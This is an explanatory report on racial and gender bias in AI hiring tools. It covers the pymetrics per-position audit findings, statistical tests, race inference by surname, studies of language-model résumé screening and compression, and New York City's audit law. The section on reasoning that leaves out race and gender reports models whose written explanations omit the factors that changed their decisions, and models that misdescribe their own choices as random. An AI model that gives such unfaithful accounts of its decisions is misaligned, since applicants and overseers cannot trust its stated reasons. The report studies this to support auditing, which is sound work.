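An audit can measure the right outcome for the right groups and still miss a bias if it combines decisions that employers make separately. The overall figures for pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for large employers, passed the four-fifths rule. But when Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined its records one position at a time in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, they found that many positions failed it. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. The company supplied them for independent research and could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it could not block the findings.

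### From games to a recommendation

Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning. In one game, players pop balloons, and the software uses their behaviour to measure their tolerance for risk. The games have no winners. The models use records of how each person plays, but not the person's name, race or gender.

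Pymetrics builds models for particular clients and jobs. At least 50 of the employer's current staff in the job play the games, and the company trains the model to distinguish their play from that of random people in its database. The model then scores each applicant from 0 to 1 on how closely they play like the current staff. In the study, a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants.

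Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, suspects that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), Bana repeats a friend's remark that avoiding risk looks very different for someone at the poverty line than for someone who has never missed a meal. Bana adds that the employees whose play trained the models were probably not diverse. Both explanations are plausible, but the study has no evidence about causes.

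### Pooled and separate results

Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The impact ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published pooled results that also passed. But US guidelines apply the threshold to each job separately, because a high recommendation rate for warehouse jobs doesn't help someone applying for a finance job.

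An invented example shows how much pooling can hide. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 | 50 | 0.71 for white applicants |
| Finance | 30 | 50 | 0.60 for Black applicants |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but the pooled figures look perfectly fair because the two biases cancel.

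Bommasani and colleagues calculated separate results for each position where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. This left 772 positions for Black applicants and 883 for Asian applicants. In the table, a flagged position had adverse impact on the group. The correction accounts for the large number of tests.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Flagged before correction | Flagged after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to flagged positions |
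|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 17.6% | 10.62% | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 8.5% | 5.32% | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6.1% | 0.80% | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 1.9% | 0.46% | 0.82% |

The 10.62% is 82 of the 772 positions with enough data to test, although the paper's introduction could be read as giving a share of all 1,746. Nobody knows how many of the other 974 would have failed the test.

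Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary of the study, explains the difference between pooled and separate results with an example much like the warehouse and finance jobs. Bana told Smith that the example is "roughly the pattern we found". Cancellation seems to be only part of the explanation, because just 4 positions in the table had adverse impact on white applicants. Dilution probably mattered more. Suppose ten jobs each have 100 Black and 100 white applicants, and each job's model recommends 58 of the white applicants. Nine models recommend 55 of the Black applicants and the tenth recommends 30. The pooled rates are then 52.5% for Black applicants and 58% for white applicants, almost exactly the real figures, although the tenth job has an impact ratio of 0.52.

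Grouping similar jobs hides nearly as much adverse impact as pooling all jobs. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants passed at 0.81, but 8 of the 48 positions tested had adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering failed as a group, with ratios of 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, based on just 8 and 10 positions respectively.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure each position separately, but the official guidance for New York City's bias audit law appears to tell auditors to merge a vendor's data across employers.

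### Chance and several hundred tests

To rule out low ratios that arose by luck, the researchers also required a large enough value of z, which compares the gap in selection rates with the gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the most-selected group, s₂ is the rate of the group in question, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. In the invented finance job, the rates are 0.50 and 0.30 and p is 0.40, so z is about 2.9 and the gap is significant.

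At this level, a test of two groups that the model treats alike gives a false alarm about one time in twenty. Over 772 positions, that could mean nearly 40 false alarms, though the requirement of a ratio below 0.8 would remove some. The researchers dealt with this by using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which works on p-values. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a limit for each:

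limit for the i-th smallest p-value = 0.05 × i ÷ number of tests

It finds the largest p-value that is within the limit for its rank, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. With 772 tests, the limit is about 0.00006 for the smallest p-value and 0.0065 for the hundredth smallest. This is meant to keep the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5% or less.

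For Black applicants, the correction reduced the number of flagged positions from 136 to 82. The corrected figure better shows how common the problem was. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a regulator with reason to investigate one employer would run only one test and might reasonably use the uncorrected result. Their test still has a small weakness, since it compares each group with the group that did best, and that group's lead may be partly due to chance.

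The legal standing of the 0.8 threshold is now in doubt. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commission approved the withdrawal two to one on 8 December 2026. Employers can still be liable under the Civil Rights Act for practices that put a group at a disadvantage, so such a test would remain useful as evidence.

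### Applications and applicants

Several accounts of the study confuse applications with applicants. In the paper, 25.87% of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. The second figure is higher because some people applied to several positions and are counted if any one of them had adverse impact. For Asian applicants, the figures are 14.74% of applications and 18.53% of applicants.

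Stanford HAI's summary misreports a share of applications as "26% of Black applicants", and HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026) repeats the mistake. Fortune's headline on Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (2026) also refers to applicants, although the article correctly refers to applications.

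The models still recommended many Black applicants for flagged positions, so applying to one did not necessarily mean losing a chance because of race. Bommasani and colleagues calculated how many more applications the models would have recommended if every group had been selected at the rate of the most-selected group. The shortfall was 11,513 applications from Black applicants (7.45% of their total) and 29,320 from Asian applicants (3.75%).

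The harm was also concentrated in positions with many Black applications. The flagged positions had about 490 each, compared with an average of about 90 across all positions. A gap in a larger position affects more people but is also easier to detect, so the difference does not show that popular jobs had more biased models. According to HRD, Bana advises employers to contractually require vendors to provide selection rates for each position and group.

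### An audit that the vendor passed

The company, pymetrics, had already passed an outside audit. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how computer scientists at Northeastern University examined its software in the summer of 2020. Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university, which it paid in full before seeing the results. The auditors kept the right to publish whatever they found. Four pymetrics employees co-wrote the paper, but they did not write or change the audit's methods or results.

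The auditors received the code for seven completed models, six of which had been put into use. They focused mostly on the seventh, which came with its data. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tests it on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who have reported their race and gender, with equal numbers from each demographic group. The company retrains any model that fails the four-fifths rule.

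The auditors confirmed that the code did this correctly and that the models did not use demographic data as inputs. They also tried to trick the system by replacing the data on an employer's staff with deliberately skewed data. The software either found a model that passed or failed to produce one fit for release. A careless or dishonest employee could in principle have released a biased model by hand, but a second data scientist had to review the work and a checklist of more than 100 questions. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues concluded in their report for clients, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, that the company "passed this audit", subject to stated limits.

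Citing this audit, Bommasani and colleagues write on their project page that earlier studies found little adverse impact because they looked at all the vendor's data together. That explanation fits the company's own pooled analysis but not the audit, which examined tests of single models. The audit more likely found little adverse impact because the people in the tests differed from the people who applied. The bias group came from past applicants to many kinds of job, while a given position might attract graduates in London or warehouse workers in Ohio. The company also chose the best-performing model that met the fairness standard, so a model could go into use with a test ratio of 0.81. A small change in who applied could then push that ratio below 0.8.

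The auditors saw this risk but were reassured by the company's statement that it retested models every year on real applicants and replaced any that failed. The audit did not cover those retests, and neither study shows how many of the 82 positions the company caught and corrected.

The parties also agreed in advance that the audit would not consider combinations of race and gender, which the EEOC's categories do not cover. Bommasani and colleagues did consider them and found that 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. This is higher than the figure for all Black applicants, but part of the increase may come from the method. Each group's selection rate is compared with the highest rate of any group, and that rate tends to be higher when there are more groups.

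### The same people rejected repeatedly

An applicant who fails at one employer normally gets a fresh chance at the next. That chance is worth less if both employers use the same vendor, as many do. By May 2023, more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies used HireVue, another screening company. Bommasani and colleagues call this dependence on the same or similar algorithms an algorithmic monoculture.

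At pymetrics, 42 models served positions at more than one employer. An applicant scored twice by the same model would get the same score both times, but this happened to few people. More often, different models scored the same game results, because pymetrics keeps a person's results for 330 days and reuses them for later applications. If the models give high scores to similar behaviour, someone rejected by one will probably do badly with the others.

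To measure this, the researchers compared actual rejections with those they would expect if each decision were independent of the others:

expected share rejected everywhere = rejection rate at position 1 × rejection rate at position 2 × …

If one position rejects 40% of its applicants and another rejects 50%, independent decisions would leave 20% of people who apply to both with two rejections. Among the real applicants to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. Independent decisions at the average rejection rate of 41.8% would have left only about 3% without one. Among applicants to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, compared with about 0.02% by the same rough calculation. The researchers used each position's own rejection rate instead, and the share of applicants rejected everywhere was higher than expected for every number of applications.

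Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% represents about 20 people. The four-application figure is more reliable because it is based on 35,712 applicants. About 84% of applicants applied only once through pymetrics, so they could not have had this problem there during the study.

A high rate of repeated rejection does not by itself show that the shared vendor is at fault, because some applicants may suit few of the jobs they apply for, and independent recruiters would also reject them repeatedly. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share rejected everywhere closely matched the share expected if the companies decided independently.

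However, Kline and colleagues had designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on which ones to reject. Real applicants differ in ability and experience, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a shared vendor from the effect of those differences. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicant quality and that this limits their finding about repeated rejection, though not their finding about adverse impact. A better test would follow real applicants who applied to similar jobs through different vendors.

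The researchers also asked whether the rejected applicants had applied to the wrong jobs. Because an algorithm gives the same answer to the same input, the researchers could have pymetrics score people for jobs they had never applied for. They drew 1,000 applicants at random and got results for 939 of them on 495 models. Each of the 939 would have been recommended by at least 52 models.

Since nobody applies for 495 jobs, a second version limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with a model the person had actually faced, an average of 145 models per person. The researchers then drew different numbers of these models at random, with each model representing one application. It took 25 applications for the share of people rejected every time to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. With 939 people, 0.1% is about one person, so the figure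 of 25 depends on a few applicants who are very hard to place. A recommendation only gets an application to a human recruiter, so people would need more applications to get an interview.

### What happened after the recommendation

The study treats "do not recommend" as a rejection. That is reasonable for positions that averaged 2,404 applications, too many for a recruiter to read in full, but employers used the scores in different ways, and some divided applicants into five bands instead of two. In earlier research on jobs with fewer applications, recruiters shortlisted between 18% and 31% of people in the bottom half of a ranking. The researchers did not know whom the employers interviewed or hired, so the effect on hiring could be smaller or larger than the effect on recommendations.

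They also could not tell whether the games predict who will do a job well. This matters legally because adverse impact can justify an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law. An employer may defend a screening method by showing that it is job-related, and the other side may answer that an equally good method would exclude fewer people. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues left this question out too because, as computer scientists, they did not feel qualified to judge it.

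Bana proposes that employers regularly let through a random sample of the applicants the model would reject and see how they perform. This would supply the evidence that ordinary hiring records lack. If these applicants did as well as the others, the employer would know that the model was turning away good people needlessly.

### Missing records of race

About 60% of the applicants in the data had no recorded race. Pymetrics told its auditors in 2020 that more than 75% of players answered its optional survey. Employers decide whether pymetrics may give the survey, so much of the missing data probably reflects employers' choices rather than applicants' reluctance. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted the harm, because they could not count affected people whose race was missing and had to leave out positions with too few answers. The impact ratios could be too high or too low if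 people who answer differ from people who don't.

Many of the applicants were also outside the United States. Only 16% listed the United States as their country, 54% listed no country, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule works as a measure anywhere, but a low ratio for a position in London does not indicate a breach of American law.

Researchers who lack records of race often infer it from surnames and addresses. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which researchers have used to study policing, lending and evictions. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) uses it for voters in Los Angeles, because California does not record race when people register to vote. The method combines two sets of figures from the US census:

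P(race | surname and place) is proportional to P(surname | race) × P(race | place)

Suppose a neighbourhood is 20% Black and 80% white, and a surname belongs to 6 in every 1,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 1,000 white Americans. Multiplying each group's share of the neighbourhood by its surname rate gives 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 for Black residents and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for white residents, so a resident with that surname has a 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.8) = 60% chance of being Black. Combining surname and neighbourhood works better than using either alone in many datasets, according to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019).

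*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) explains that the census often undercounts minority groups and that its surname files leave out many of their rarer names. The method therefore makes more mistakes about some groups than others. The formula also assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are spread evenly across places, but families with similar origins often live near one another. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) found that this clustering causes systematic errors, and reduced them by using voter records that show where particular surnames are common. Even with better guesses, a broad category such as "Asian or Pacific Islander" could still hide a bias against one nationality, much as pooled jobs hid the bias at pymetrics.

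Even a fairly accurate guess about applicants' race can distort an audit. Suppose a model selects 40% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.67. An auditor sorts 200 applicants by their most likely race. Of the 100 people labelled Black, 60 are Black and 40 are white. Of the 100 labelled white, 10 are Black and 90 are white. The model selects 48 people from the first group and 58 from the second, so the auditor calculates a ratio of 0.83 and passes the model.

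The error can also exaggerate a gap. If Black applicants from mostly white areas are selected more often than other Black applicants, and the method counts them as white, the applicants still labelled Black will have a lower selection rate than Black applicants as a whole.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) gives the general condition under which the standard estimate of racial disparities is unbiased. People with the same surname, address and other recorded details must have the same average outcome whatever their race. A model that scored people only by their address would meet this condition. The pymetrics models scored people on how they played games, which could differ by race even among neighbours with the same surname. Bommasani and colleagues had no applicant names and used only self-reported race.

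## Language models tested on benchmarks and in realistic use

Pymetrics tested its models on people who differed from the eventual applicants. Tests of language models can also mislead because a model's answer depends on everything in the prompt, including text unrelated to the applicant. A model may do well on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, and then treat applicants differently once an employer adds its own instructions.

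### Ranking résumés by similarity

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) examined three embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. An employer can use such a model to rank résumés by how closely they match a job description.

The study used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. The researchers put a name at the top of each résumé and varied only the first name. The surname was always Williams, whose holders are about equally likely to be Black or white. For each job description, they selected the best-matching 10% of résumés and checked whether any group appeared more often than chance would explain.

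Each comparison comprised 27 tests, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the race tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% of the gender tests and women's in 11.1%. White men's names had an advantage over Black men's names in every test. These results show how often a gap appeared but not its size.

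The result for race depended on how common the names were. In the main test, the white names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, which is roughly the ratio of white to Black people in the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. Part of what looks like a racial preference may therefore be a preference for familiar names, which would still disadvantage Black applicants whose names are rare.

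### Adding the employer to the prompt

A chat model can also read a résumé and answer directly whether to interview the person. Earlier studies had found that a short instruction against bias made such models treat groups almost equally. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) checked whether this held for prompts closer to what an employer would write. (Marks works at Anthropic, which makes some of the models they tested.)

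Researchers took 111 information technology résumés, changed the names and pronouns, and compared how often each model recommended an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, which ranged in length from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on the principles of fair hiring. One instruction explicitly ruled out both favouring and harming disadvantaged groups.

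With simple prompts, the interview rates for Black and white applicants were at most about 2 percentage points apart in the four open models. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

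Asking those three models to reason briefly before answering removed the gap. It returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this test because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone. The largest gap was 12 points when averaged over the four instructions against bias, and some single combinations reached 15. Wherever the added details produced a bias, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, and the gender gaps were generally smaller.

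The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity in Meta's page that might have explained the direction of the gaps. The gaps also appeared with a description of Palantir, a data company, and a job in Texas.

Some of the increase in measured bias may occur simply because the models recommended most applicants with the simple prompts, which left little room for a difference between groups. Gemma 2 27B recommended 95% of applicants with these prompts, and two equally large groups that average 95% can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Mistral Small recommended 87% with the simple prompts and only 40% with the realistic ones. The realistic result is still more useful, because an employer with hundreds of applicants has to be strict.

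The realistic prompts were still simpler than real hiring, since most had no detailed job description.

### Reasoning that leaves out race and gender

Employers may not be able to detect a model's bias by reading its written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no mention of race or gender. They also looked at 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and none of the model's explanations mentioned either one.

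In one example, the model evaluated the same military IT specialist's résumé under two names. It recommended interviewing Tamika Williams because the applicant's government experience was transferable, but rejected Todd Baker partly because the experience was mostly in government and the military. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, so the inconsistency is visible only when the two are compared. A single pair could differ by chance, so the evidence of bias comes from the gap in recommendations across many résumés.

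Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such omissions in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A language model read sample applications and suggested details that might affect a decision, such as gender, religion or fluency in Spanish. The system then added or removed each detail and compared the decisions. It reported a hidden bias if the detail made a statistically significant difference and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

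All seven models in the study had at least one hidden hiring bias in favour of women or applicants with Black-sounding names, with effects of about 3 to 5 percentage points. The résumés came from Karvonen and Marks, so the results are not fully independent confirmation. In a test on loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often and cited religion in only 12.4% of the changed decisions.

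The models' outputs did mention race or gender in many other tests. However, the system counted "gender is not a factor" as a mention, so it could leave out a bias that an output had explicitly denied. A model's description of its own choice can also be wrong. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that when models described their choices between two people as random, the choices were far from evenly split.

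### Correcting the model from inside

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while it reads a prompt. At each layer of the model, they averaged this activity over texts about white people and over texts about Black people. The difference between the averages gave them a direction associated with race. They then moved the activity for every applicant to the midpoint along that direction:

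corrected activity = activity − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

Suppose the average position is 4 for white people and 2 for Black people. An applicant at 3.7 and another at 1.9 would both move to 3, so the later layers could no longer use this position to distinguish them. The researchers did the same for gender.

The researchers found the directions using short invented scenarios, but the correction also worked on real résumés, even when the only clue to race was membership of a college alumni network, such as Howard University's or Georgetown's. In the four open models they corrected, the remaining gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5.

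The correction had side effects. The table shows how many applicants each model recommended with realistic prompts and how its score changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Recommended before | Recommended after | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.1 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.5 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.1 points |
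| Gemma 3 12B | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.7 points |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in recommendations mainly to the removal of bias. That cannot be the whole explanation for Gemma 3 12B, because closing a 12-point racial gap by raising the lower group's rate would raise the average by only 6 points. The correction seems to have also made this model more lenient. Applying the correction requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model does not normally have.

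### Why studies disagree about who is favoured

Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which measure similarity between texts, and mostly found an advantage for white and male names. Karvonen and Marks found the opposite in chat models, which have had alignment training and answer a question about a person.

The age of the model may matter too. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 chat models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white person. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, recommended only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 510 pairs, or 2.12% of the total. Kline, Rose and Walters found a similar gap among human employers. The 13 models from 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo also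 favoured men, while most later models favoured women.

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in alignment training reversed the bias. That is plausible, but only one of their models dates from before 2024, and they did not compare the same model before and after this training. The trend may not continue, since GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap on race or gender.

Results also depend on what researchers ask a model to do. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in versions for men and women of six racial or ethnic groups. Each model did this in two roles, as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men than for women.

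Part of that gap came from wording, because Keita and colleagues had described the men with words like "decisive" and the women with words like "empathetic". In a follow-up with four of the models, they varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The wording affected salaries in all eight combinations, and the name, title and pronouns affected them in four.

| Study | Task | Advantage by race | Advantage by gender |
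|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Match résumés to jobs | Mostly white; more often Black with equally common names | Mostly men |
| Karvonen and Marks | Choose whom to interview, with realistic prompts | Black | Women |
| Gao and colleagues | Choose whom to interview, with short profiles | White in the 2023 model; Black or neither in later ones | Men in the 2023 model; women or neither in later ones |
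| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Varied between models | Men |

The direction of a model's gender bias can vary between decisions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire women and rated them as more qualified, but recommended paying them less. Some models recommended paying women about 89 cents for every dollar offered to men. An auditor who checked only interview recommendations would conclude that these models favoured women.

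In most of the recent tests of hiring decisions, language models favour women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a study of 22 models and 70 professions in which nearly all the models preferred women. But an employer cannot rely on this pattern, because the model, the names, the task and the prompt can all change the result.

### Names in real ChatGPT conversations

People also use chatbots for themselves, to write a résumé or a story, and the chatbot may have access to their names. This was true of about 15% of ChatGPT chats when OpenAI studied it. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether the name affected the reply. They started with about 1.1 million real prompts, took the first message of each chat, and generated new replies as if users with different names had sent it.

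To protect privacy, the researchers removed personal information from the chats and had GPT-4o compare the replies, so people did not have to read them. They published only totals and general descriptions from the private data. They used public collections of chats for examples and for checks by human raters.

The researchers gave GPT-4o two replies to the same message without indicating which name had produced each one. GPT-4o then judged whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. In an earlier version, the researchers specified which group each reply was for, and GPT-4o labelled almost any difference a stereotype, often even after they swapped the groups.

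Replies also vary by chance, so the study subtracted reversed stereotypes:

net rate = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

A user who asks for "ECE" projects could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If women and men each get the education reply half the time, 25% of woman-man pairs fit the stereotype (the woman gets education and the man gets engineering) and 25% reverse it, so the net rate is zero. If women get the education reply 60% of the time and men 40%, 36% of pairs fit the stereotype and 16% reverse it, so the net rate is 20%.

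In random English chats, the net rate of gender stereotypes was below 0.1% in the newer models. The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-3.5 Turbo also stayed below that level. Story-writing requests produced the most stereotypes, with a rate above 2% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The study found no significant difference in reply quality by gender or race.

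These rates are low, but 0.1% of ten million chats would still be 10,000. The rate was roughly twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats as when it came from a profile the user had written.

The measurements are less reliable for race. GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated at 0.86 with the average human rating, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and white names. Eloundou and colleagues' own results show a correlation of 0.69 for the largest Llama model on the same comparison, although they write that models from other companies did not agree substantially better with people.

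The method cannot detect a bias that depends on how a person writes. Both replies answer the same message, so if ChatGPT gave worse answers to people who write in African American English, both replies would be equally bad and the comparison would show no difference. The study also covered only the first reply in each chat and could not show how the differences affected users. Its 66 named tasks accounted for about 30% of prompts, so it could have missed a bias in a rarer task.

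OpenAI has kept using this kind of test, and its safety reports for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 both list a first-person fairness evaluation. The company has also worked on political bias, a different question. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that OpenAI measured 30% less political bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models.

### When the deployed model is a different copy

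Even a realistic test can miss a bias if the company deploys a different version of the model from the one tested. A provider may update the model behind a product, or a company may compress it to run on cheaper hardware. The usual compression method is quantization, which stores the model's internal numbers less precisely. A 16-bit number might be stored in 4 bits, which allow only 16 different values.

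In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compressed ten open models in five ways each and compared the 50 compressed models with the originals on 13 bias benchmarks. On one benchmark of longer conversations, 21% of answers changed from biased to unbiased or the reverse, even where the average score had not changed significantly. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, 13% to 14% of answers did.

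Changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as they can in pooled hiring figures. A model might give biased answers to 300 of 1,000 questions before compression. If compression makes 100 of those answers unbiased and 100 previously unbiased answers biased, the total is still 300, even though 200 answers have changed.

Hua and colleagues also found that compression affected groups differently. In one compressed model, the share of biased answers fell by 14.1 percentage points for questions about short people, and in another it rose by 18.6 points for questions about men. These figures come from models of very different sizes, although the paper describes them as a range within the same model. Across the compressed versions of the larger model, the changes were −10.3 and +7 points, still a wide difference.

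Answers were most likely to change when the original model's uncertainty was high. Milder compression, which used 8 bits per number, significantly changed about 2% of the average bias scores, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods. Larger models were not consistently more stable, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems. The multiple-choice results are more reliable than the free-text results, which were judged by an automated classifier that overcounted changes on at least two benchmarks.

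Compression also changed the models' rankings. On the conversation benchmark, one small model moved from fifth place to first and another from second to fourth. A company that picks the least biased model from published scores and then compresses it may no longer have the least biased one.

### What continuous monitoring would need

To find biases that appear only in use, a company would have to keep testing the system it runs. It could take a sample of recent applications, change the name or another clue to group membership, and test both versions with the same model, instructions and company description that it uses for real applicants. OpenAI already tests with realistic prompts, though for a different purpose. In its GPT-5.5 report, it uses prompts that resemble real traffic, with identifying details removed, to estimate how often the model produces disallowed content.

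Paired tests detect only the effects of clues that testers thought to change. To find other biases, the company also needs records of real applicants that include their group, the model's recommendation and the recruiter's decision.

Both methods need enough cases. Suppose a model recommends 50% of group A and 48% of group B, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The usual approximation for real applicants is:

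applicants needed per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen 80% power and 5% significance level. The formula gives about 9,800 people in each group. If only 5% of applicants belong to group B, the company needs about 5,200 of them, or about 103,000 applicants in total. By comparison, the average pymetrics position had 2,404 applications. Detecting a gap between selection rates of 50% and 40%, which is at the four-fifths threshold, would take only about 385 people per group.

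Paired tests need far fewer cases, because the two versions of an application are identical in everything else:

pairs needed = 7.85 × share of pairs with different answers ÷ gap²

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different answers in 5.8% of Gao and colleagues' pairs. At that rate, a company could detect a 2-percentage-point gap with about 1,140 pairs. The company would not need to know any applicant's race, because it would supply the names.

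Weekly tests at the 5% significance level would give two or three false alarms a year even for a fair model. Arcuschin and colleagues dealt with repeated testing by using a very strict significance threshold for early results and relaxing it as cases accumulated. They also stopped tests that were unlikely to find anything, and the two rules together saved about a third of the computing requests. Their method requires a maximum sample size fixed in advance, so a company could not run one test indefinitely and would have to start a new one at set intervals and whenever the model or the prompt changed.

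## New York City's bias audit law and the Workday lawsuit

Pymetrics paid for an audit and later gave researchers its records, but most companies keep such records private. New York City has forced some disclosure since July 2023 by requiring employers to audit their hiring tools and publish the results. Rejected applicants can also sue, and a court can then order a company to hand over evidence. *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in California in 2023, is the first lawsuit to challenge AI screening software broadly. Neither the audits nor the lawsuit has yet produced a reliable account of how a widely used hiring tool treats different groups.

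### What the city requires

New York's Local Law 144 applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to assess people for a job or promotion, but only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), software meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says in its guide *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law does not cover software that searches for people who have not applied.

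Every year, an independent auditor must calculate how each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two fares. If the tool selects people, the auditor uses selection rates. If it gives them scores, the auditor uses this rate instead:

scoring rate = members of the group who score above the median of everyone scored ÷ all members of the group who were scored

The auditor then calculates impact ratios from these rates. The employer must publish the rates and ratios, the number of applicants in each group, the number whose group is unknown, and the source of the data. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least 10 business days' notice that it will use such a tool.

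The median is a poor guide if the employer interviews only the highest scorers. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and 52 from A and 48 from B score above the median. The published ratio is 48/52, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 15 from A and 5 from B, the ratio for interviews is 5/15, or 0.33.

The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

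### Why a missing audit proves little

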